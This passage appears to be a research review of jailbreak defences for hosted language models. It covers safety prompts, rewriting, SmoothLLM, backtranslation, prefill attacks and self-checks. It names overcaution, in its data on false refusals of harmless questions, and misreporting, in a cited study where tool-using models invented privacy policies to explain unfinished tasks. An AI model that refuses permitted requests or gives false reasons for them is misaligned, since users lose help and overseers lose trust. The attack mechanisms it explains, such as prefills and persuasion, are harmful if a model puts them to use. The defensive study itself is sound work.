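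| Method | Text added | Source of the wording | Gradients from an open model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | Instruction before and after the message | A person, or GPT-4 revising drafts | No |
| Goal prioritisation | Priority rule, two examples, request for analysis | A person | No |
| Refusal examples | One or two earlier exchanges | A model's own refusals | No |
| RPO | 20-token suffix | Search against three kinds of attack | Yes |
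| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | 15-token prefix | Search against an evolving attack string | Yes |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | Readable instruction | Model rewrites, then search | Yes |

### Does the optimised text transfer?

Mo and colleagues' prefix looks very effective on models whose gradients the search can use. It cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B, and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. The handwritten self-reminder did almost as well on Llama-2-7B, at 1.4%, but on Vicuna-7B it left the success rate of all five attacks unchanged to the percentage point. That is surprising for a defence that changes every prompt, and both Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues measured some benefit from a reminder on Vicuna-7B. The result may partly reflect how Mo and colleagues applied the reminder.

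The developer of a hosted model has to hope that defensive text found by searching on another model will also work on theirs. The most encouraging evidence comes from RPO on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The suffix found on Llama-2-7B lowered PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 6% on GPT-3.5. In the same experiment, however, ordinary refusal examples lowered it to 10% on GPT-4 and 8% on GPT-3.5. These differences amount to four requests on GPT-4 and two on GPT-3.5, so the suffix was not clearly more effective than examples anyone could write in a few minutes.

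The gains were also much smaller on HarmBench, whose requests cover more kinds of harm. RPO lowered GPT-4's average attack success rate over six attacks from 19.2% to 15.7%, and nearly two thirds of that improvement came from GCG. PAIR's success rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, even though RPO's search had trained against it. RPO therefore cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 by 88% on the first benchmark but only 8% on HarmBench. The benchmarks used different judges, which may explain some of the gap, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to unfamiliar attacks and types of request.

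Their paper also contains a theorem about unfamiliar attackers. As printed, its lower bound on the gain rises when new attacks are more often stronger than the training attacks, which is the opposite of the accompanying explanation, so the experiments are a better guide. Mo and colleagues also report good transfer to closed models, with attack success lower than or comparable to that under other defences. This is consistent with optimised text working on hosted models, but doesn't show that it works much better than good handwritten text. RPO held up in its inventors' own adaptive tests on open models, where PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20%.

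### Why instructions work, and why they cause false refusals

A safety instruction could help a model recognise harmful requests, or the model may already recognise them and the instruction may just make it readier to refuse. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested these explanations by examining the hidden states of eight open models with about seven billion parameters each. They wrote 100 pairs of harmful and harmless questions, each pair sharing a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture a moment on camera. They ran every question without a safety instruction and with each of three different ones.

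The analysis used the last layer's hidden state at the final input token of each run, reduced to a few dimensions that capture most of the variation. Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The prompt moved both groups in similar directions, which usually made refusal more likely.

Their model of refusal makes the side effect easy to see. If $h$ is the reduced hidden state, the estimated probability of refusal is

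$$\sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $w$ points in the refusal direction. Suppose that an instruction adds 2 to $w^\top h + b$ for every request. A disguised harmful request that starts at −1 goes from a 27% chance of refusal to 73%. A harmless question that starts at −4 goes from 1.8% to 11.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one shift can produce both the benefit and the false refusals.

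The Llama-2 version tested complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so there was nothing to recover, but adding Llama-2's official safety prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. In OpenChat-3.5, the same prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 67% to 12% and raised refusals of harmless ones only from 0% to 2%. OpenChat-3.5 had little or no dedicated safety training, so reactivating such training can't fully explain the prompt's effect. These results are for plain questions, though, whereas a role-play jailbreak also gives the model competing instructions.

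Zheng and colleagues used the finding to build Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), a white-box method. It replaces the tokens of the safety prompt with vectors trained to push harmful requests further along the refusal direction and harmless ones back. This allows a rare direct comparison between a written safety prompt and a white-box version of it. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the eight models complied with an average of 49.4% with no prompt, 10.3% with the written prompt and 1.4% with DRO. The written prompt therefore achieved 39.1 of DRO's 48.0 percentage-point reduction, a recovered share of about 0.81. With GCG suffixes added, the rates were 54.1%, 13.3% and 3.1%, for a recovered share of 0.80.

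Those shares overstate how well the written prompt does, because it also refused 7.1% of harmless questions, compared with 2.0% for DRO. A developer also cannot simply copy DRO's improvement into words. When Zheng and colleagues looked up the nearest real token to each trained vector, 18 of 24 optimised prompts matched the original text exactly, and the other six differed only slightly. The gain came from small adjustments to the vectors, which text sent to a hosted model cannot express.

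Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reached a similar conclusion from replies alone. They gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, and separated two quantities used in signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

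The average $c$ was 0.302 when prompts told the model to refuse harmful requests and 0.553 when they told it to answer directly, and $c$ was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. If $d'$ stays at 2.4, close to the reported averages, that drop in $c$ raises the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. Making the prompts more explicit also lowered $c$ without reliably raising $d'$.

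Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but used only 28 to 30 requests for each of these three. The requests in this analysis were also direct, without jailbreaks. The results are therefore decent evidence about the mechanism, but they don't show how many jailbreaks a safety instruction would stop on a current hosted model.

If safety instructions mostly shift the threshold for refusing, they should help most when the model has detected the harm but something else in the prompt favours answering, and less when a disguise hides the harm. Instructions that make the model do extra work, such as the written analysis in goal prioritisation, may still help when the harm is disguised.

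### Newer models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are a better test of this possibility. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used attacks that are recognisably harmful only when the model combines information from across a long text. A system prompt asking the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information substantially improved safety in all three models tested. Its effect on refusals of sensitive but harmless questions varied by model. The instruction may have helped the models detect harm they would otherwise have missed, but some of the gain could also have come from a lower threshold for refusing.

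Persuasion was harder to counter. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt cut an open model's compliance from 59.3% to 46.2% when attackers used logical appeals, and from 49.4% to 42.4% when they misrepresented their purpose. Those are defence success rates of only 22% and 14%. Averaged over all the ways of reworking the requests, compliance was 19.0% with the prompt and zero after fine-tuning the model's weights.

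Sometimes the instruction doesn't help at all. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tested a self-reminder on three diffusion language models, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Attack success stayed at around 70% on HarmBench and rose on JailbreakBench for all three. Most hosted models don't work this way, so this result is stronger evidence that a defence may fail on a new kind of model than that it will fail on ordinary ones. Side effects are hard to predict even on ordinary models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that false refusals under both self-reminders and goal prioritisation varied greatly by model and dataset.

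A safety instruction can also make refusals less honest. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examined four models that use outside tools, for example to retrieve a medical record. With safety language in the system prompt, all four more often invented a privacy or security policy to explain why they had not completed a task. With a neutral prompt, they tended to report falsely that there was no data. On a homework site, a model might tell a pupil that a nonexistent rule forbids an answer, and a developer who counted only refusals would count this as a success.

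## How much does rewriting the user's message recover?

A developer can also alter the user's message before the hosted model receives it to try to break the jailbreak, whereas a safety instruction leaves the jailbreak in the prompt and tries to outweigh it. The premise is that many jailbreaks depend on their exact wording, while ordinary requests still work after small changes. For example, a pupil who misspells "photosynthesis" still gets an explanation of it.

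*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to expect small changes to a message to stop automated attacks. Such attacks usually start from a request that the model refuses and revise it over many rounds until one version works. Most similar versions fail, so a small change to the successful one will often produce another failure. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on suffixes found by GCG, which succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. Some kinds of random change to 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the success rate to below 1%.

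The premise is weaker for jailbreaks that work through their meaning, such as role-play scenarios, because a paraphrase keeps that meaning. Rewording can also preserve part of a gibberish attack, since even gibberish may carry some meaning. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 requests with GCG suffixes. In 83 of them, the suffix became a readable instruction, such as a demand for a certain format or a cheerful tone. People who saw a reply to one of two such prompts, along with paraphrases of both, matched the reply to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

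### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

The simplest rewriting defence asks a second model to paraphrase the message and sends only the paraphrase to the protected model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and tested three small open models against GCG suffixes:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, paraphrased | Plain harmful request, no attack |
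|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect, but attack success rates fell only to the level for plain requests. Alpaca answered almost any request, so paraphrasing could recover hardly any refusals. The success rate on Alpaca fell slightly below the plain level because GPT-3.5 sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful request, and Alpaca then received that refusal as its prompt. Current hosted models refuse plain requests much more reliably than Alpaca did, so paraphrasing can recover more refusals on them if it removes the disguise.

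Paraphrasing made ordinary answers about 10% to 15% worse on a standard benchmark. GPT-3.5, the paraphraser, sometimes answered a question instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then replied by thanking the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, which would lose much of a longer message such as a pasted essay. In a separate test with full access to an open paraphraser, they found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder when the attacker can't see the paraphraser's weights.

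Retokenisation changes how the text splits into tokens without changing the text itself. A tokeniser normally builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and this defence skips a random share of the merges, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". With 40% of merges skipped, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. The defence also raised the share of harmful requests with no attack added that Vicuna answered, from 6% to 11%, perhaps because its safety training had used only normally tokenised text. On a hosted model, the provider's software does the tokenising, so a developer can only imitate this method by adding spaces or other characters.

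### SmoothLLM and its vote

A single random alteration may miss the part of the message that matters. SmoothLLM therefore makes several altered copies and takes a vote:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the user's message.
2. In each copy, it changes a random $q$% of the characters, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or replacing one continuous stretch.
3. It sends every copy to the model.
4. A judge labels each reply as a successful jailbreak or not.
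5. It picks a reply at random from the majority and returns it to the user.

Suppose that each copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$. The probability that the vote defeats it, with ties going to the defence, is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

| One altered copy defeats the attack | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
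| 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |

Adding altered copies of the message to a vote strengthens the defence if one altered copy usually defeats the attack. If the attack usually survives rewording, each added pair of copies weakens the defence, so a developer would do better to send one altered copy than to hold a vote.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so a developer shouldn't put an average across prompts into it. Suppose one altered copy defeats half of the attack prompts 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The average is 55%, for which the formula gives 59% with five copies. But the vote actually defeats 99% of the first group and 6% of the second, or about 52% overall.

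A developer could avoid the majority problem by refusing whenever the model refuses any copy. If the model refuses each copy of an attack 30% of the time, this rule would catch 83% of attacks with five copies. But if the model also refuses altered copies of a harmless question 5% of the time, the same rule would block about 23% of those questions.

In the original tests, SmoothLLM with more than six copies and scattered character replacements cut GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama-2. On Vicuna, just two copies cut the rate from 98% to 13.9%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, which writes readable prompts. It cut PAIR's success rate by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, though by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. It also reduced ordinary performance. With only 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama-2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical reasoning fell from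 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues also tested a version of GCG adapted to SmoothLLM, and it did no better than ordinary GCG. GCG needs gradients, which random character edits don't provide, so they optimised the attack against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM. The result is weak evidence of robustness, because attacks that others tailored to SmoothLLM have mostly succeeded.

SmoothLLM came with a mathematical guarantee, which assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success fades gradually instead. For GCG on Llama-2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the success rate after $k$ changes as

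$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

According to this curve, about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that after at least $k$ changes the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let $X$ be the number of changed characters that land in the suffix. Then

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(X \ge k)$$

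If a message has $n$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and the defence changes $c$ at random, then exactly $i$ changes land in the suffix with probability $\binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{c-i}/\binom{n}{c}$. Summing this over every $i$ from $k$ upwards gives $\Pr(X \ge k)$, the probability that at least $k$ changes land there. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, a 240-character message has a 100-character suffix, the defence changes 24 characters, $k$ is 6 and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Then $\alpha$ is at least about 0.93, well within the range where voting helps. This bound is more realistic than the original, but a developer has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. It also doesn't cover an attacker who designs a suffix to withstand random edits, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't adapt.

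### Rewriting that keeps the meaning

Random character edits damage harmless messages along with harmful ones. Semantic smoothing keeps SmoothLLM's vote but has a language model rewrite each copy instead. Ji and colleagues used seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. Spelling correction can strip out a gibberish suffix but does little to a request hidden in a fluent story, whereas a summary may drop the story and keep the request.

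They therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each message. They rewarded it when the model refused a jailbreak or answered a harmless request correctly. The training needs only the model's replies, so a developer could do the same for a hosted model. The trained network mostly chose summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless requests.

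On Vicuna-13B, semantic smoothing cut the success rate of existing PAIR prompts from 100% to 20%, compared with 46% for SmoothLLM with scattered replacements. The model's win rate on ordinary requests fell from 86.9% to 84.4%, compared with 58.7% under SmoothLLM. Choosing the rewrites at random left PAIR's success rate at 44%, higher than the 28% from summarising every copy. This is consistent with the voting formula, since a majority of weak rewrites can outvote a good one.

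Semantic smoothing helped less when PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model. It cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 76% to 34%, a defence success rate of 55%, compared with 80% against existing prompts. On GPT-3.5, the defence success rate was 62%, compared with 70% against existing prompts. Semantic smoothing kept a good part of its benefit against an attacker who learns from replies, but each copy of the prompt needs one call to rewrite it and another to answer it.

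Another approach trains one model to produce a single good rewrite. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, first trained a two-billion-parameter rewriter on pairs of original and improved prompts. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the rewriter tries different rewrites and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward was

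$$R = \lambda R_q + (1-\lambda) R_s$$

where $R_q$ is a score for the quality of the protected model's reply and $R_s$ comes from a guard model's estimate that the reply is safe. A penalty kept the rewriter from drifting too far from its first version.

Wang and colleagues trained the rewriter using Llama-2-7B's replies, then placed it unchanged in front of two hosted models. Averaged over three attacks, attack success fell from 36.0% to 11.3% on GPT-3.5 and from 14.0% to 3.3% on GPT-4o. Plain paraphrasing reduced it slightly more, to 6.7% and 2.7%, but made ordinary answers worse, while the trained rewriter improved them. GPT-4o's win rate against a fixed reference model rose from 47.9% to 55.4% with the rewriter and fell to 42.7% with paraphrasing. This makes the rewriter one of the few defences that harmless users might want. However, these tests used fixed attacks. The safety reward also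 doesn't distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer to a distorted question, so the drop in attack success isn't purely a gain in refusals.

### Backtranslation

Attackers choose every word of the message but have less control over the model's reply. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the reply to infer the request behind a disguised message. The protected model first answers the message, and the defence holds back the answer from the user. If the answer is not a refusal, a second model guesses what request could have produced it, choosing the most harmful guess if there are several. The protected model then receives that guess as a new request. If it refuses, the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

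A jailbreak about robbing a charity might involve an elaborate story, but the answer will still contain a plan for a robbery, so the request guessed from it will probably be for a robbery plan, stated plainly. Like paraphrasing, the method relies on the model refusing plainly worded harmful requests. It can fail when the answer is in a cipher the second model can't read.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with SmoothLLM and paraphrasing on 50 harmful requests. They ran PAIR once against the undefended model, reusing the resulting prompts on each defence, and once against each defended system. These were the attack success rates:

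| Model | PAIR's target while writing prompts | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Undefended model | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | Defended system | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | Undefended model | 36% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Defended system | 36% | 18% | 46% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | Undefended model | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
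| Vicuna-13B | Defended system | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |

On Vicuna-13B, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing looked very effective against reused attack prompts but did not help once PAIR could see the defended system's replies. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little, including the cases where a defence did slightly worse than no defence. Two other teams also ran PAIR directly against SmoothLLM on this model. Ji and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 76% to 48%, while Lin and colleagues found a reduction from 69% to 63%. The size of the remaining benefit is uncertain, but all three results are much worse than the original SmoothLLM tests would suggest.

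Backtranslation also did best against persuasive prompts, which argue for an answer in ordinary language. On GPT-3.5, these prompts succeeded 92% of the time with no defence, 80% with SmoothLLM, 62% with paraphrasing and 30% with backtranslation. An argument remains persuasive when it is misspelled or reworded, so this kind of attack can survive rewriting.

To prevent false refusals, the full method checks that the guessed request fits the original answer. It calculates how likely the protected model is to give that answer to the guessed request, which requires token probabilities for a given text. Wang and colleagues left out this check for GPT-3.5, and the model's quality score on ordinary requests still fell only from 8.71 to 8.60 out of 10. A developer could also limit the second reply to about 20 tokens, which is enough to recognise most refusals. In a test on Vicuna-13B, this limit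 cut the average time per ordinary request from 87 seconds to 50, compared with 42 for the undefended model. It may work less well on newer models that refuse only in part.

### AlcaTRAz: learning where to put punctuation

In September 2026, Reš and colleagues published a much larger test of the idea that small edits break jailbreaks. Their defence, AlcaTRAz, inserts punctuation marks into the user's message according to a learned tree of rules, leaving the words intact. Each rule specifies a position as a fraction of the message's length and puts punctuation before the token there, after it, or on both sides. The same rules apply to every message, so the defence needs only one call to the protected model and no vote.

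To learn the rules, Reš and colleagues used genetic programming. They began with 50 random trees and, over 105 generations, kept the best, recombined their branches and made random changes. The search looked for the tree $\mathcal{R}$ that maximises

$$-\sum_i J\big(M(T_{\mathcal{R}}(p_i)), g_i\big) - \lambda \sum_i \frac{|T_{\mathcal{R}}(p_i)| - |p_i|}{|p_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is a jailbreak prompt, $g_i$ is the harmful aim behind it, $T_{\mathcal{R}}$ inserts the punctuation and $M$ is the model. $J$ is the judge's severity score out of 10, and the second sum penalises longer prompts. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, lengthening a prompt by 60%, the most the rules allow, adds a penalty of only 0.006 points, while a harmful answer can add 10. The objective doesn't reward good answers to harmless questions, so any protection for the users who ask them comes from the limit on how much punctuation the rules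 can add.

The search used only 230 training prompts, but scoring 50 trees on all of them for 105 generations takes about 1.2 million calls to the model. Few developers would want to send a provider that many harmful prompts, so most would have to use a rule that someone else had learned. Reš and colleagues found that one rule worked across many models. They tested it on 33 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters, using 1,120 harmful requests, each in plain form and under 22 types of attack. This gave nearly 850,000 scored replies with the defence and as many without it.

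| | No defence | AlcaTRAz |
|---|---|---|
| Most common severity score | 10 | 2 |
| Mean severity score | 6.65 | 4.48 |
| Replies scoring 8 to 10 | 49.8% | 26.9% |
| Replies scoring 0 to 2 | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Mean score for answers to harmless questions (10 is best) | 8.62 | 8.35 |

The most common score shifted strikingly, but more than a quarter of the replies were still seriously harmful. Results also depended heavily on the attack. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for one cipher attack, but only from 10 to 8 for random search, which repeatedly changes a suffix and keeps whatever works best. Reš and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who would probably choose random search because it can easily continue with the punctuation in place.

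Reš and colleagues also compared AlcaTRAz with three other defences, scoring each by adding the reduction in severity to the change in the score for harmless questions. On the overall averages, AlcaTRAz gained 1.90 points and RA-LLM, which randomly drops tokens, gained 0.79, while goal prioritisation lost 2.25 and the guard model Llama Guard lost 2.17. Llama Guard had by far the lowest severity score, 1.30, but it scored only 1.10 on harmless questions, which is suspiciously low for a filter designed to let ordinary requests through. Lin and colleagues found that a later version of Llama Guard wrongly flagged at most 4% of ordinary requests, so the low score may come from how Reš and colleagues set up the filter, as they acknowledge.

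It isn't clear that the rule had to be learned, because the paper doesn't compare it with the same amount of punctuation in random places. The judge that guided the search also scored the final test, so the rule may partly exploit that judge's biases. The harmless questions were short and factual, so they wouldn't show whether stray punctuation makes long messages hard for the model to follow. A long jailbreak could therefore get a low score because the model couldn't follow it rather than because it refused. Testing longer harmless messages on hosted models would help show how much of the gain comes from refusal.

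### Searching for a change that triggers a refusal

The defences above rely on the model refusing an altered message. Lin and colleagues' detector, from May 2026, instead searches for an alteration that makes the model refuse, and treats finding one as a sign of a jailbreak. It alters embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. It first moves the last token's embedding in a few directions that worked on earlier jailbreaks, then tries random noise. If any attempt within a fixed limit produces a refusal, the detector flags the message. On three open models, it flagged between 0% and 2% of harmless messages.

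This is a white-box method, since a developer can't change the embeddings of a hosted model. It therefore gives a direct comparison with SmoothLLM. If we count every failed attack as a refusal, the recovered shares on Vicuna-13B are:

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Noise detector | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 1% | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% | 52% | 26% | 0.47 |
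| Example-based attack | 95% | 55% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Random search | 89% | 68% | 11% | 0.27 |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 0% | 0.20 |

AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that draws on several jailbreak strategies. SmoothLLM did nearly as well as the detector against GCG suffixes, which it was designed to stop, but recovered less than half as much as the detector against the other attacks. Even these shares overstate its usefulness, because it cut Vicuna's win rate on ordinary requests from 61.5% to 27.8%, while the detector left the win rate almost unchanged.

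Lin and colleagues also built a version for hosted models. It runs the search on an open model, converts the altered embeddings to the nearest real words and sends the altered messages to the hosted model. If the hosted model refuses any of them, the defence treats the original as a jailbreak. This caught 33% of PAIR prompts on GPT-4.1 and 27% on Gemini 2.5 with one altered message, and 71% and 83% with many. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the rates with many messages were 56% and 76%. Lin and colleagues report no false alarm rates for these two models. This is a serious gap because each extra message is another chance for the model to refuse a harmless request.

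The detector also did well in its inventors' own adaptive test, in which they reran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo against the defended open models. PAIR's success rate rose from 0% to 2% on Vicuna-13B and stayed at 4% on Qwen2.5-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo's rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna-13B, from 10% to 17% on Llama-2-7B and from 29% to 30% on Qwen2.5-7B. This is a fair test of attackers who revise their prompts after reading replies, but a moderate one, because both attacks are general-purpose and neither explicitly optimises for resistance to noise. Lin and colleagues didn't rerun random search or GCG, the attacks best suited to optimising for it, and they ran no adaptive test on the version for hosted models.

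## How much does an appended turn recover, and how much more do hidden states give?

Rewriting defences change the request, which the attacker has disguised. A developer can instead let the model write part or all of an answer, then add a turn to the conversation and see how the model responds to its own text. The answer is often easier to judge than the request, because usable instructions for something dangerous are recognisable however the attacker framed the question.

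### Why models continue answers they would have refused to start

In a prefill attack, someone supplies the first $k$ tokens of the model's answer, $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k$. If $x$ is the request, the model then draws its first token of its own from

$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k)$$

In the text models learn from, an answer that begins by agreeing usually continues that way. Refusal training counters this mainly at the start of an answer, because that is where refusals appear in the training examples. Researchers call the result shallow alignment.

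A pupil on the homework site normally can't mount this attack directly, because they can't write any of the model's turn. But a jailbreak that gets the model to begin a harmful answer leaves it in much the same position, and researchers can use prefills to study that position under controlled conditions.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, gave small open models a short, agreeable opening to continue. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without the opening and only three with it. The request comes before the opening, so the opening can't change the request's hidden states. A probe reading those states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, with an average harm score of 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.055 for harmless requests.

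Kwon then blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefill. In a version of the model without safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of other text left it at 64%. The prefill therefore seems to work mostly through ordinary text continuation, which happens even when there is no safety mechanism to defeat. The same attack was somewhat weaker on larger models. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests, and a 14-billion-parameter model refused 15%.

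*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked the process token by token in other open models, measuring how strongly the hidden states pointed towards words of refusal and words for harm. Both signals weakened as the prefill grew longer, but only the refusal signal fell to the level of harmless requests, so a later check still has a harm signal to detect.

A provider can also train the model to refuse partway through an answer, which researchers call deep alignment. The usual method inserts refusals at random points within the first hundred or so tokens of harmful training answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how deep the effect goes by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each token of an unsafe answer without safety training ($\pi_u$) and with it ($\pi_a$):

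$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_a(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A staged training method raised the average $\delta$ between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. With natural logarithms, this means safety training made a typical unsafe token about 8,100 times less likely, instead of 27 times. Prefill attacks also became less effective, but deep alignment has not generally solved the problem. With the method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), such attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time, though much less often than with the comparison methods.

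A developer can't retrain a hosted model in this way, but can append a new turn. The model then starts a new answer with the harmful text in its context, and refusal training has the most effect at the start of an answer.

### Asking the model about its own answer

The simplest version of this idea is self-examination. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) put the finished answer into a fresh prompt and asked a model whether the text was harmful. The checking model, which could be another copy of the one that wrote the answer, received only the answer, so the jailbreak in the original request could not influence it directly.

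The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B. With the question placed after the text, GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful replies and all of Llama-2's, with no false alarms. Llama-2 caught just as many, but it also flagged 9% of its own harmless replies and 38% of GPT-3.5's. Placing the question before the text raised those false alarm rates to 42% and 80%. Llama-2's false alarms included a reply explaining how to open a spreadsheet.

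This was an easy test, because Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful replies from Llama-2 and left out GCG, which they couldn't get to work. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) tested self-examination against seven jailbreaks, with much less uniform results. It reduced the average attack success rate from 74% to 25% on one model and from 67% to 29% on another. But against CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, it reduced the rate only from 96% to 86% on the first model and from 100% to 82% on the second. The answer to such an attack is also code, so its harmful content may be disguised from a check that reads it, much as the request was disguised from the model.

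### Any-Depth Alignment

Self-examination asks an explicit question. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that the assistant header can be enough by itself. Their first method, which they call rethinking, goes like this:

1. After every 100 tokens or so of the answer, the software makes a copy of the conversation, including the unfinished answer.
2. It adds the assistant header to the end of the copy, as if the model were about to start a new turn.
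3. The model writes up to 20 tokens from there.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal phrase, the software stops the real answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the real answer continue.

The second method also adds the header but doesn't generate any text. It reads the hidden state $h$ at one of the header's tokens and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful as $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Zhang and colleagues fitted $w$ and $b$ on 600,000 examples, sampled every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless conversations. Across several families of models, this probe classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. A probe on the last token of the answer did consistently worse, which suggests that the header brings together information otherwise scattered through the text.

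The header probe is a white-box method. Re-inserting the header requires control over the chat format but not access to hidden states. Both methods insert the same tokens, so comparing them shows what reading the hidden states adds.

### The paired test on Gemma

Zhang and colleagues prefilled the replies of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer to each request in four standard sets. The table shows how often each defence then refused or raised a flag. The last column shows results without a prefill on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

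| | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-examination | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Re-inserted header | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

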